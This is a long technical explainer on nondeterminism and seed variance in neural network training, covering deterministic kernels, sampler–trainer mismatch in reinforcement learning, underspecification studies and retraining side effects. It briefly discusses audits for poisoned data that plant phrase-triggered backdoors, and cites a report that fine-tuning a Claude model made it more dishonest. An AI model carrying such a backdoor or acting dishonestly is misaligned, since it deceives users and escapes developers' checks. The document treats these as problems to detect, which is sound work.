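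PyTorch's deterministic mode substitutes deterministic kernels where they exist and raises an error where they do not, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). But in an experiment on Nvidia's GH200 chips, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that a rerun matched bit for bit at only 30% of token positions, and deterministic mode did not help. The cause was the attention routine in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations. Disabling that routine made every position match and did not slow the program. The experiment concerned text generation, but there is equal reason to check training programs that call the same library.

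Long runs rarely finish without a restart, so restarts deserve more care than they usually get. Gensyn's run, for example, took seven segments. Besides the weights, a restart needs the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the state of every random generator and the exact place in the data. Gensyn also saved the partly filled piece of text that was waiting for more tokens. After each restart, the team repeated some steps from the earlier segment and compared hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes.

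### Why small differences grow

The simplest case is a model with one weight, *w*. Each step subtracts the gradient *g*, multiplied by a small number *η* called the learning rate:

*w*(next) = *w* − *η* *g*(*w*)

Suppose a second run starts a tiny distance *d* away. Its gradient differs by about *h* × *d*, where *h* is the curvature of the error, the rate at which the gradient changes with the weight. After one step the distance is

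*d*(next) ≈ (1 − *η* *h*) *d*

Near the bottom of a valley in the error, *h* is positive, so with a small learning rate the two runs move closer together. On a ridge between two valleys, *h* is negative and they move apart. With *η* = 0.1 and *h* = −1, the gap grows by 10% a step, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ would reach 1 after about 240 steps, and by then the runs may be in different valleys. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and negative curvature in only some directions is enough to separate two runs.

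An early study, *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020), trained an image classifier 50 times with the same seed and 50 times with different seeds. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.0 percentage points with the same seed and 2.7 with different seeds. Morin and Willetts concluded that the GPU accounted for nearly 74% of the standard deviation. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the GPU's share of the total variance would be about 55%. With 50 runs in each group, the ratio of 0.74 also has a standard error of about 0.1.

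But Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, used a more careful design and found that the effects of the different sources of variation are not additive. They trained a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, about 90% accurate, 100 times for each source while holding the others constant. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for cuDNN's unordered arithmetic. Varying all four together gave 0.26, compared with the roughly 0.47 expected if the effects were independent and additive. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images whichever source varied.

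Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They picked one weight in the first layer and changed its last bit, a shift of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their example. After one pass through the training data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three, but both models finished training at about 90% accuracy. Over 100 such runs, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of images, about as many as when every source of nondeterminism varied.

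Any source of randomness that affects the weights therefore produces nearly the full amount of variation. An engineer who sets every seed but doesn't fix the order of GPU additions will still see almost all of it. Linear models trained on the usual classification error, whose error surface has a single valley, are an exception. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such models, no test prediction changed, but the instability returned when they added a single hidden layer.

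Both of these experiments used software and small image models from five or more years ago. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked when in training a run is most sensitive. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed one copy, and then trained both copies deterministically with the same batches and random choices. They then measured how far the error rose along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise, called a high barrier, means that the copies ended in different low-error regions.

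At the start of training, disturbing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbance had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point a disturbance had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Larger batches, a slower rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network each reduced the sensitivity, but combining the last two did not remove it at the start of training. The distance between the runs did not grow exponentially, so the one-weight formula explains why differences can grow but does not predict how fast.

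This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Summers and Dinneen. They trained deterministically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let one source of randomness vary, and the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when it varied from the start. But Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything afterwards identical, while Summers and Dinneen let the source act at every remaining step. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and two models in the same valley can still disagree about individual images. A single fault probably does less harm late in a run than at the beginning, but unordered additions introduce faults at every step.

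Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights, is generally more stable than training from random weights, but not reliably so for language models. In BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint trained the longest had the highest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks.

*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), on language models with one-bit weights, reports that reruns with the same seed differ in final error by up to about 0.02 nats, or about 2% in the typical probability the model gives the correct next token. The runs differed only in the order in which the GPU added numbers. In one less stable setup, that order could determine whether training stalled.

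### What determinism costs

In 2021 Summers and Dinneen reported that deterministic cuDNN reduced training speed by about 15%. Qiang and colleagues consider that most operations in today's language models can be made deterministic with little slowdown. Matrix multiplication, for example, rarely needs split sums in training, because large batches keep the GPU busy without them. Attention is an exception, since the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, has up to 37.9% less throughput than the ordinary one. If the ordinary pass took a fifth of a training step, using the deterministic one would make the whole step up to about 12% longer.

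Each core takes one block of earlier tokens and processes the later blocks that attend to it. The gradient for each later block is a sum of contributions from many cores. To add these contributions in a fixed order, FlashAttention-3 makes the cores take turns, which slows the computation because cores sit idle while they wait.

Qiang and colleagues keep a fixed order but rearrange the work so that cores spend less time waiting for their turns. In the simplest version, core 3 starts with block 3, core 4 starts with block 4, and each wraps around to the beginning after the last block, so no two cores need to add to the same total at once. In language models, about half of the block pairs are empty because tokens draw only on earlier ones. A further rearrangement for this case pairs long jobs with short ones, which halves the time in their theoretical model. On real Nvidia H800 GPUs, the backward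 pass ran at most 1.28 times as fast, because cores take time to signal each other and the more complicated schedule can run out of the fastest memory. The average gain was around 5% when the forward pass and other operations were included.

The slowdown can be greater on ordinary processors. Intel's mathematics library gives identical results only while the program, the set of processor instructions and the number of threads stay fixed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes Intel's warning that fixing the instructions can more than halve the speed.

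Developers of large models have nevertheless adopted deterministic training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for pre-training, later training and inference, with what the developer calls "minimal performance overhead". Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry, and that their 5% gain matches internal experience on thousands of GPUs.

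Getting the same results on different kinds of hardware requires more than a fixed order of addition. Many chips can compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation that rounds once, or as a multiplication and an addition that each round. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if the machine rounds once, but 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61. Compilers choose whichever method suits the chip, so Gensyn's software forces separate rounding everywhere. Chips also handle numbers extremely close to zero differently. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default, so the software makes every chip replace them with zero.

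With these rules, Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 27.8 days. A typical step took 28 seconds, which works out to about 3,500 tokens per second per GPU. By a rough count of the arithmetic, that is about 3% of an H100's peak speed, while well-tuned runs often reach a third or more. Some of that gap may come from unoptimised software rather than the rules, but getting matching results across different hardware seems to slow training much more than getting repeatable results on one cluster.

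### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning adds a problem that fixing the random seed does not solve. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most systems use one fast program to write the answers (the sampler) and another to compute the gradients (the trainer). Both load the same weights, but they round differently and so give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The trainer therefore updates the model using answers drawn from a slightly different distribution than the one it computes.

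The usual gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the trainer's own probabilities. If π(*y*) is the probability that the trainer gives to an answer *y*, and μ(*y*) is the sampler's, the standard correction multiplies that answer's contribution by

π(*y*) / μ(*y*)

Weighting each answer by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's makes answers that the sampler produces too often count for less. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Long answers can therefore get extreme weights, and practical methods cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio exceeds a limit.

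Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways and tracked the KL divergence between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities, a measure of how far they differ that is zero when they are identical. In the run without a correction for this difference, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the divergence rose sharply, around step 318. With the correction, training was smooth and the divergence stayed near 0.001, apart from occasional spikes. In the third run, the sampler and trainer agreed to the last bit, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training was smooth without any correction. With only one run of each kind, the experiment shows that a mismatch can accompany a collapse and that training can be smooth without the correction when the two agree exactly, but it doesn't show how often uncorrected runs fail.

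*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the less demanding remedy of switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, which rounds eight times more finely. The switch made the mismatch about 24 times smaller when measured over whole answers.

They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring it close to 100% on this set. They ran the comparison in two training frameworks, so the figures below come in pairs.

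| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the mismatch | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| Correction token by token, with a cap | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| Correction by whole answer, discarding extremes | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain correction by whole answer | FP16 | 99% | Stable and fast |

In FP16, the choice of method hardly mattered. Keeping the trainer in BF16 and running the sampler in FP32 also prevented collapse, but made the sampler almost three times slower. The gap between the trainer and the sampler grew before every collapse, which makes it a useful early warning.

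FP16 has a smaller range, so very small gradients can fall outside it. The usual remedy is to multiply the error by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that extremely large models might still overflow. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and one with 30 billion that uses only some of its weights for each token.

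Unlike the other remedies, the common corrections need an additional forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the computation. Corrections also suit the weights to the trainer's arithmetic, although customers will use the model with the sampler's. Qi and colleagues argue that Thinking Machines' approach is slow and does not directly address the mismatch. This is true of deterministic sampling alone, but Thinking Machines also changed the trainer to match the sampler, which removed the mismatch.

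The objection that determinism is too slow has weakened. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang cut the overhead of deterministic sampling to about 34% and, with a training project called slime, achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Another difficulty was that the sampler and trainer often spread the model over different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) handles this by adding numbers in a fixed tree. For example, eight numbers are always summed in pairs, then in fours, then all together, whether one GPU holds all eight or two GPUs hold four each.

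Even when the sampler and trainer match in every forward pass, atomic adds in the backward pass can make two runs diverge. Conversely, a run in which the sampler and trainer disagree can be fully repeatable, and it will then collapse at the same step every time. FP16 or a correction for the mismatch may be enough for an engineer who only wants stable training, but reproducing the run requires both programs to be deterministic, including the random draws that choose each token.

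### What a repeatable run is good for

Repeatable training runs are most commonly used for debugging. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions sudden spikes in the error, whose numerical cause is easier to find if the spike can be reproduced. During development, Gensyn had a similar problem when gradients in one part of the model grew beyond 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. The team changed one component at a time, including the attention kernel, the data sampler and the learning rate, until the instability disappeared when they removed the 8-bit rounding of the weights. If the runs had also differed by chance, any one of these changes might have seemed to help even if it had no effect.

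An exact record also lets auditors check where a model came from. A published recipe does not prove that the developer followed it, and a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers. With Gensyn's model, an auditor can recompute a step from the published data and check that the result matches bit for bit. Recomputing one step would take a single H100 about 22 minutes, and the whole run would take it more than three and a half years, so Gensyn asks many auditors to check different steps. Together they have to check nearly every step to reliably catch a single altered one. If they check a random 1% of the steps, they have a 99% chance of missing it.

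Being able to repeat a training run exactly does not make the model good. During development, Gensyn's 8-bit attention code returned a gradient of zero for part of the model, and the team noticed only because other gradients slowly rose after 116 billion tokens. An exact rerun would have reproduced the bug. The finished model averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model trained on ten times as much text, averages 31.9. The audit would pass a model with either score, and it would also pass one trained on harmful data, provided the developer had declared the data. Because the run used only one seed, 42, repeating it does not show how a model trained with a different seed would behave.

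### A checklist

- Decide whether the run has to repeat on the same cluster or on other hardware, since the second is far more expensive.
- Give the initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout their own recorded seeds.
- Turn on the framework's deterministic mode and resolve every error it raises, then test the result instead of trusting the setting.
- Run the first hundred steps twice with the real model, text length and number of GPUs, and compare a hash of the weights after each step. Small test models may use different kernels.
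- If the hashes differ, go to the first step where they do and compare the gradients layer by layer.
- Stop a run halfway, restart it from the saved state and compare it with an uninterrupted one. Repeat this with a different number of GPUs if the cluster may change size.
- Pin the library, driver and compiler versions, and repeat the two-run comparison after any change to them.
- In reinforcement learning, have the sampler and trainer score the same tokens throughout the run, and investigate if the gap grows.
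- If exact repetition costs too much, publish the conditions and train several models. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) pins 129 software packages and a fingerprint of its data, makes no claim of bitwise repeatability, and reports three seeds for each method.

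## Measuring how much identically trained models differ

To find out how much a model depends on its seed, an engineer has to train several models with different seeds and compare them on ordinary test data and on inputs unlike the training data.

### Why a held-out test cannot choose between them

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, established underspecification as a problem in practical systems. Their definition starts from the training distribution *P*, the source of both the training examples and the held-out test. The risk of a model *f* is its expected loss on examples drawn from *P*:

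*R*(*f*) = E[ loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*) ]

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is the correct answer, and the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. If *R*\* is the lowest risk that the training procedure can reach and *ε* is a small tolerance, the near-optimal set is

*F*\* = { *f* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*\* + *ε* }

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of *F*\*. This is a problem when they behave differently on inputs from another distribution. A held-out test, however large, is no basis for choosing between them, because it only estimates *R*(*f*), which is nearly the same for all of them.

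D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects *β* others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5% in the second. The starting value of *D* in the fitting program determines which version it returns.

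Some failures come from misleading patterns in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information in the training images, so a model would have to use them to minimise its expected loss, and every retrained copy would share the defect. Retraining with new seeds helps to identify such failures. If all the copies fail in the same way, the cause is probably the data, whereas if they fail in different ways, the data did not determine that behaviour.

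### Running the comparison

1. Keep the data, code and settings fixed, and train several models that differ only in their seed.
2. Score each model on the held-out test and confirm that the scores are nearly equal. Record their mean and standard deviation.
3. Compute the disagreement rate for every pair of models and take the average.
4. Run every model on stress tests and record the standard deviation on each. Check whether the models that did best on the held-out test also do best here.

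A stress test can score a model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. It can also use inputs from a new source, such as a different camera, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

The average disagreement rate between models trained with different seeds is the noise floor for any later comparison. Suppose a team changes its model's architecture, and the new model disagrees with the old one on 12% of test items. If two runs of the old recipe already disagree on 11%, the new architecture changes the answers barely more than a new seed would.

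Saving each model's numerical scores as well as its final answers is also useful, because two models may give the same answer to an item even though one was close to giving another. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes disagreement as the region between two models' decision boundaries, which test accuracy does not measure, and proposes comparing the scores before a threshold turns them into decisions.

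A few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If *K* runs have a standard deviation of *s* and their scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

*s* √((*K* − 1) / *b*) to *s* √((*K* − 1) / *a*)

where *a* and *b* are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
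| 3 | 0.52 *s* | 6.28 *s* |
| 5 | 0.60 *s* | 2.87 *s* |
| 10 | 0.69 *s* | 1.83 *s* |
| 50 | 0.84 *s* | 1.25 *s* |

If ten runs give a standard deviation of 0.20 points, the true value could be from 0.14 to 0.37. A standard deviation of 0.30 from ten runs of another recipe would therefore not show that the second recipe is less stable.

Ten runs can also miss a rare failure. If one seed in ten produces a defective model, ten runs will include none 35% of the time. An engineer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

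### What D'Amour and colleagues found

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, varying only the seed. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier. These all started from one checkpoint trained on a much bigger collection, but differed in their fine-tuning seed and in the method used to set the starting weights for fine-tuning.

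The stress tests included ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
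| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On ordinary images, the ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but any two copies gave different predictions for 16.0% of the images on average. On pixelated images, the standard deviation of accuracy was more than twenty times as large. The copies that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the best on damaged ones, and a copy's score on one kind of damage was a poor predictor of its score on another.

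Chance errors on individual images could not have produced the spread in accuracy on pixelated images. If a model's errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation over 50,000 images at 19.7% accuracy would be at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or 0.18 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so some copies are better than others at recognising pixelated objects.

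More training data and a larger model made BiT far more accurate and reduced its disagreement rate on ordinary images to 6.4%. But its spread on images with changed contrast was larger than ResNet-50's, so scaling up had not removed the underspecification.

Their medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. They fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. The AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test (*z* = 2.47, one-sided *p* = 0.007).

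The new-camera set had only 287 images, however, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. Even if the models were equally good, chance errors would spread their scores about 3.6 times as widely on the smaller set. D'Amour and colleagues intended the *z*-test to rule out sample size as the explanation, but the test they describe compares the two standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and may not remove this effect. Their comparison of two individual models is more convincing. The models' predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on every familiar camera, but differed markedly on the new one.

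Across ten models for diagnosing skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. A test that shuffled the skin-type labels indicated that most of this extra variation came from small samples. Only one skin type, with 798 images, had a spread in accuracy that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the time of day in the records used for testing and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and varied more. The changes reversed many decisions by two models that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. One of these models relied much more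 than the other on when and how hospital staff order tests.

The seed can also affect social bias. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had similar accuracy but differed much more in how they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a related task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar levels of bias. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss part of the variation in bias.

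These experiments probably understate the problem, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, because they varied little besides the seed. Developers make many other fairly arbitrary choices, such as the batch size and the learning rate, and each could lead to a different member of *F*\*.

### Language models that learn different abilities

BERT is small and old by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs of text-generating models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the training program shuffled and packed the text.

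Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give different answers to 37.5% of questions.

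Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. One possible reason is that language models at first rely mostly on how common each word is, which they all learn from the same text, whatever their seed. They may diverge as they learn to use context.

Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had spikes in their training loss, so an engineer watching the training log could have spotted them. Ten models are too few to estimate how common such outliers are, since the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

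A mean and standard deviation can be misleading when some runs learn an ability and others do not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters: models that could handle the longer sums and models that mostly could not. If half the runs score 0% and half score 80%, the mean is 40%, though no run scored close to that. Plotting every run before calculating a spread can reveal such clusters.

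Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. To use less compute than training from scratch, they reset its last layers to random values 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, one cluster scored near zero because its models had not learned to answer in the required format. Models in the other cluster scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 copies scored around or above that level. A model three times larger did so even at 10%.

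Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the loss, which changes smoothly. This suggests that the clusters do not come just from scoring answers as right or wrong, which can turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in score. The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence than full training runs would be, because all 80 copies inherited most of their weights from the same model.

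Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism in the full training runs from *PolyPythias*. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Depending on the seed, some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, though at different points in training. With only ten models at each of these sizes, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

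When a model did learn the task, the probability it assigned to the correct answer jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. At the same time, some of its attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, developed recognisable patterns, such as attending to an earlier copy of the current text. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the one just before. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability, so whether a small model can do the task seems to depend largely on whether these patterns have formed yet during training.

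The noise floor also applies to research on a model's internal workings. Researchers often compare a model before and after further training and attribute any internal difference to that training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a five-seed experiment in which the internal feature that changed the most in one run did not change the most in any other run. It also reports that, among recent studies of how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals, its authors know of none that compares the change with the variation between repeated runs.

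All this evidence comes from small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion weights each, but their checkpoints are not public. Larger models seem to learn the tested abilities more reliably, but they may learn harder abilities as unreliably as small models learn number repetition.

### Does the variation matter?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in test accuracy is noise from the limited size of the test set, and that different seeds usually produce equally good models. He trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, with 64 passes through the data each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

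To see whether the high-scoring seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of models that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Retraining until a model scores well would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

His explanation is that the models make nearly independent errors. If *n* is the number of test images and *e*ᵢ is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong, then for a large test set

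variance of test accuracy ≈ variance of true accuracy + (1/*n*²) Σ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)

True accuracy here means accuracy on the whole distribution the test images came from. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.033 points for true accuracy.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simpler rule. If the models are equally good and their average error rate is *e*, the standard deviation of their accuracy on *n* test items should be about √(*e* / 2*n*). With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test items, that is 0.7 points. A standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds is therefore no reason to think that any of the models is better, but one of 3 points would indicate a real difference. The rule assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that of the images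 that 30% of runs call a cat, 30% are cats.

Jordan's results on ordinary test data agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet and found that a test-set spread of 0.118 points reflected a true spread of only 0.034 points. D'Amour and colleagues found that their 0.11-point spread on ImageNet was consistent with errors scattered at random among the models.

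They also agree about shifted inputs, which Jordan treats as an exception to his conclusion. For the same 1,000 networks, the true spread was 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. With a spread of 0.257 points, 50 runs would typically include two whose true accuracy on drawings differs by more than a point.

Jordan's other exception is unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. With the larger model, trying several seeds and keeping the best would have produced a real improvement.

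Jordan's data show that identically trained networks can disagree about individual cases even when their average accuracy is nearly the same. One of his test images was classified correctly by 36.2% of the 60,000 networks, so two runs chosen at random differ in whether they get it right 46% of the time. Such differences are independent across images, so they cancel out over a large test set and average accuracy hardly changes. This averaging does not help a patient whose scan is misclassified after retraining.

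Pairs of Jordan's networks trained for 128 passes through the data disagreed on 5.19% of test images, close to their error rate. Jordan discusses a theorem by Jiang and colleagues that the two rates are equal if the runs are calibrated as a group. But accuracy alone is not always enough to estimate disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies had an error rate of 24.1% but disagreed on only 16.0% of images.

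Jordan's argument therefore justifies using a single run to estimate average accuracy, provided that training is stable and the inputs resemble the training data. But it does not show that it is safe to replace one trained model with another when a person depends on a particular answer, or to use either model at a hospital with a new camera.

### What can reduce the variation, and at what cost

Training for longer does not reliably reduce the differences between runs. Summers and Dinneen trained networks for 50 to 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 and found a similar spread in performance throughout. Randomly altering the training images may help. Jordan compared networks trained without these alterations to networks trained with them on only a fifth of the data. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times larger without the alterations.

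An ensemble runs several models on each input and averages their predictions. This usually raises accuracy on familiar data. Jordan's networks trained without image alterations averaged 87.5% individually and reached 91.2% as a large ensemble. Ensembles can also make individual answers more repeatable, but when runs are closely split, repeatability improves slowly as models are added. If 60.7% of runs classify an image correctly, as in another of Jordan's examples, and the rest all choose the same wrong class, two single models differ on it 48% of the time. Two separate ensembles of eleven, each deciding by majority vote, still differ 36% of the time. If most runs are wrong about an image, a larger ensemble will be wrong about it more consistently.

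An ensemble of eleven models takes eleven times as much computation to train and, without further optimization, eleven times as much to run. It also includes any bad models the training procedure produces. On most of D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, an ensemble needed more models to beat the best single model than it did on ordinary images. On pixelated images, even the average of all 50 models did not beat the best one. Ensembles can also help a system decide which inputs to refer to a person, because disagreement among the models may mean that an input is unlike the training data.

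D'Amour and colleagues suggest that choosing one model for its behaviour on stress tests may work better than averaging several. The developer still has to train several models, but only one runs in the finished product, so almost all the extra computation is in training. Building the stress tests also requires people who know how the system will be used.

The gain from picking the best of several models depends on how much they truly differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.2. For ResNet-50 on pixelated images, the gain is nearly 4 points from ten runs and a little over 5 from 50. Both gains are small compared with BiT's 36-point advantage, so choosing the best seed is no substitute for a better training recipe.

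A model chosen for its score on one stress test may also be ordinary on the next, since scores on different tests are only weakly related. Engineers should therefore check the chosen model on fresh stress-test data, as Jordan did by splitting his test images. If its advantage disappears, the model was chosen only because of a lucky score.

**Adding constraints to training** removes unwanted members from *F*\* before training returns one of them. In the epidemic example, clinical data on how long patients stay infectious would fix *D*, and the early growth rate would then determine *β*. For the kidney model, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the inputs. The new model did just as well on the ordinary test and could no longer use the recorded time as a shortcut, but it could still respond to which medical tests the staff had ordered.

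Constraints add little computation when a model runs and may not require training many copies. They mainly require experts to identify which behaviour to rule out and find a way to express it in training. Each constraint leaves all other underspecified behaviours unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues expect no loss of ordinary accuracy when underspecification is the only problem, because *F*\* already contains good models that satisfy the constraint. But preventing the skin-cancer classifier from using ink marks would lower its score on the ordinary test, because the marks helped on the training distribution. Its score would fall even if it worked better in a clinic where nobody had drawn any marks.

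A developer can also combine these methods by constraining training, discarding the models that fail a stress test and averaging the rest. For a large language model, repeating all of pretraining may be too expensive. The developer can still fine-tune one pretrained checkpoint with several seeds, but this does not measure the effect of the pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues therefore advise treating a stress-test result as a fact about one checkpoint, not about the architecture or training method that produced it.

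## Foreseeing what retraining on new data will change

Retraining on new data, unlike retraining with a new seed, is meant to change a model's behaviour, but it usually changes more than the developer intended. A model fine-tuned on customer emails may become worse at arithmetic, or more willing to help with dangerous requests, even though none of the emails mentioned either.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a report by Anthropic that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after deployment.

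### Why a narrow change spreads

A neural network does not keep each skill in its own set of weights. Many of the same weights contribute to every answer, so adjusting them to correct one answer also moves others. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose a courier predicts a parcel's delay in days as

delay = *a* × overseas + *b* × heavy

where "overseas" is 1 for a parcel going abroad and 0 otherwise, and "heavy" is 1 for a heavy parcel and 0 otherwise. After the original training, *a* and *b* are both 1. The model predicts a delay of one day for a light parcel going abroad, one day for a heavy parcel at home and two days for a heavy parcel going abroad.

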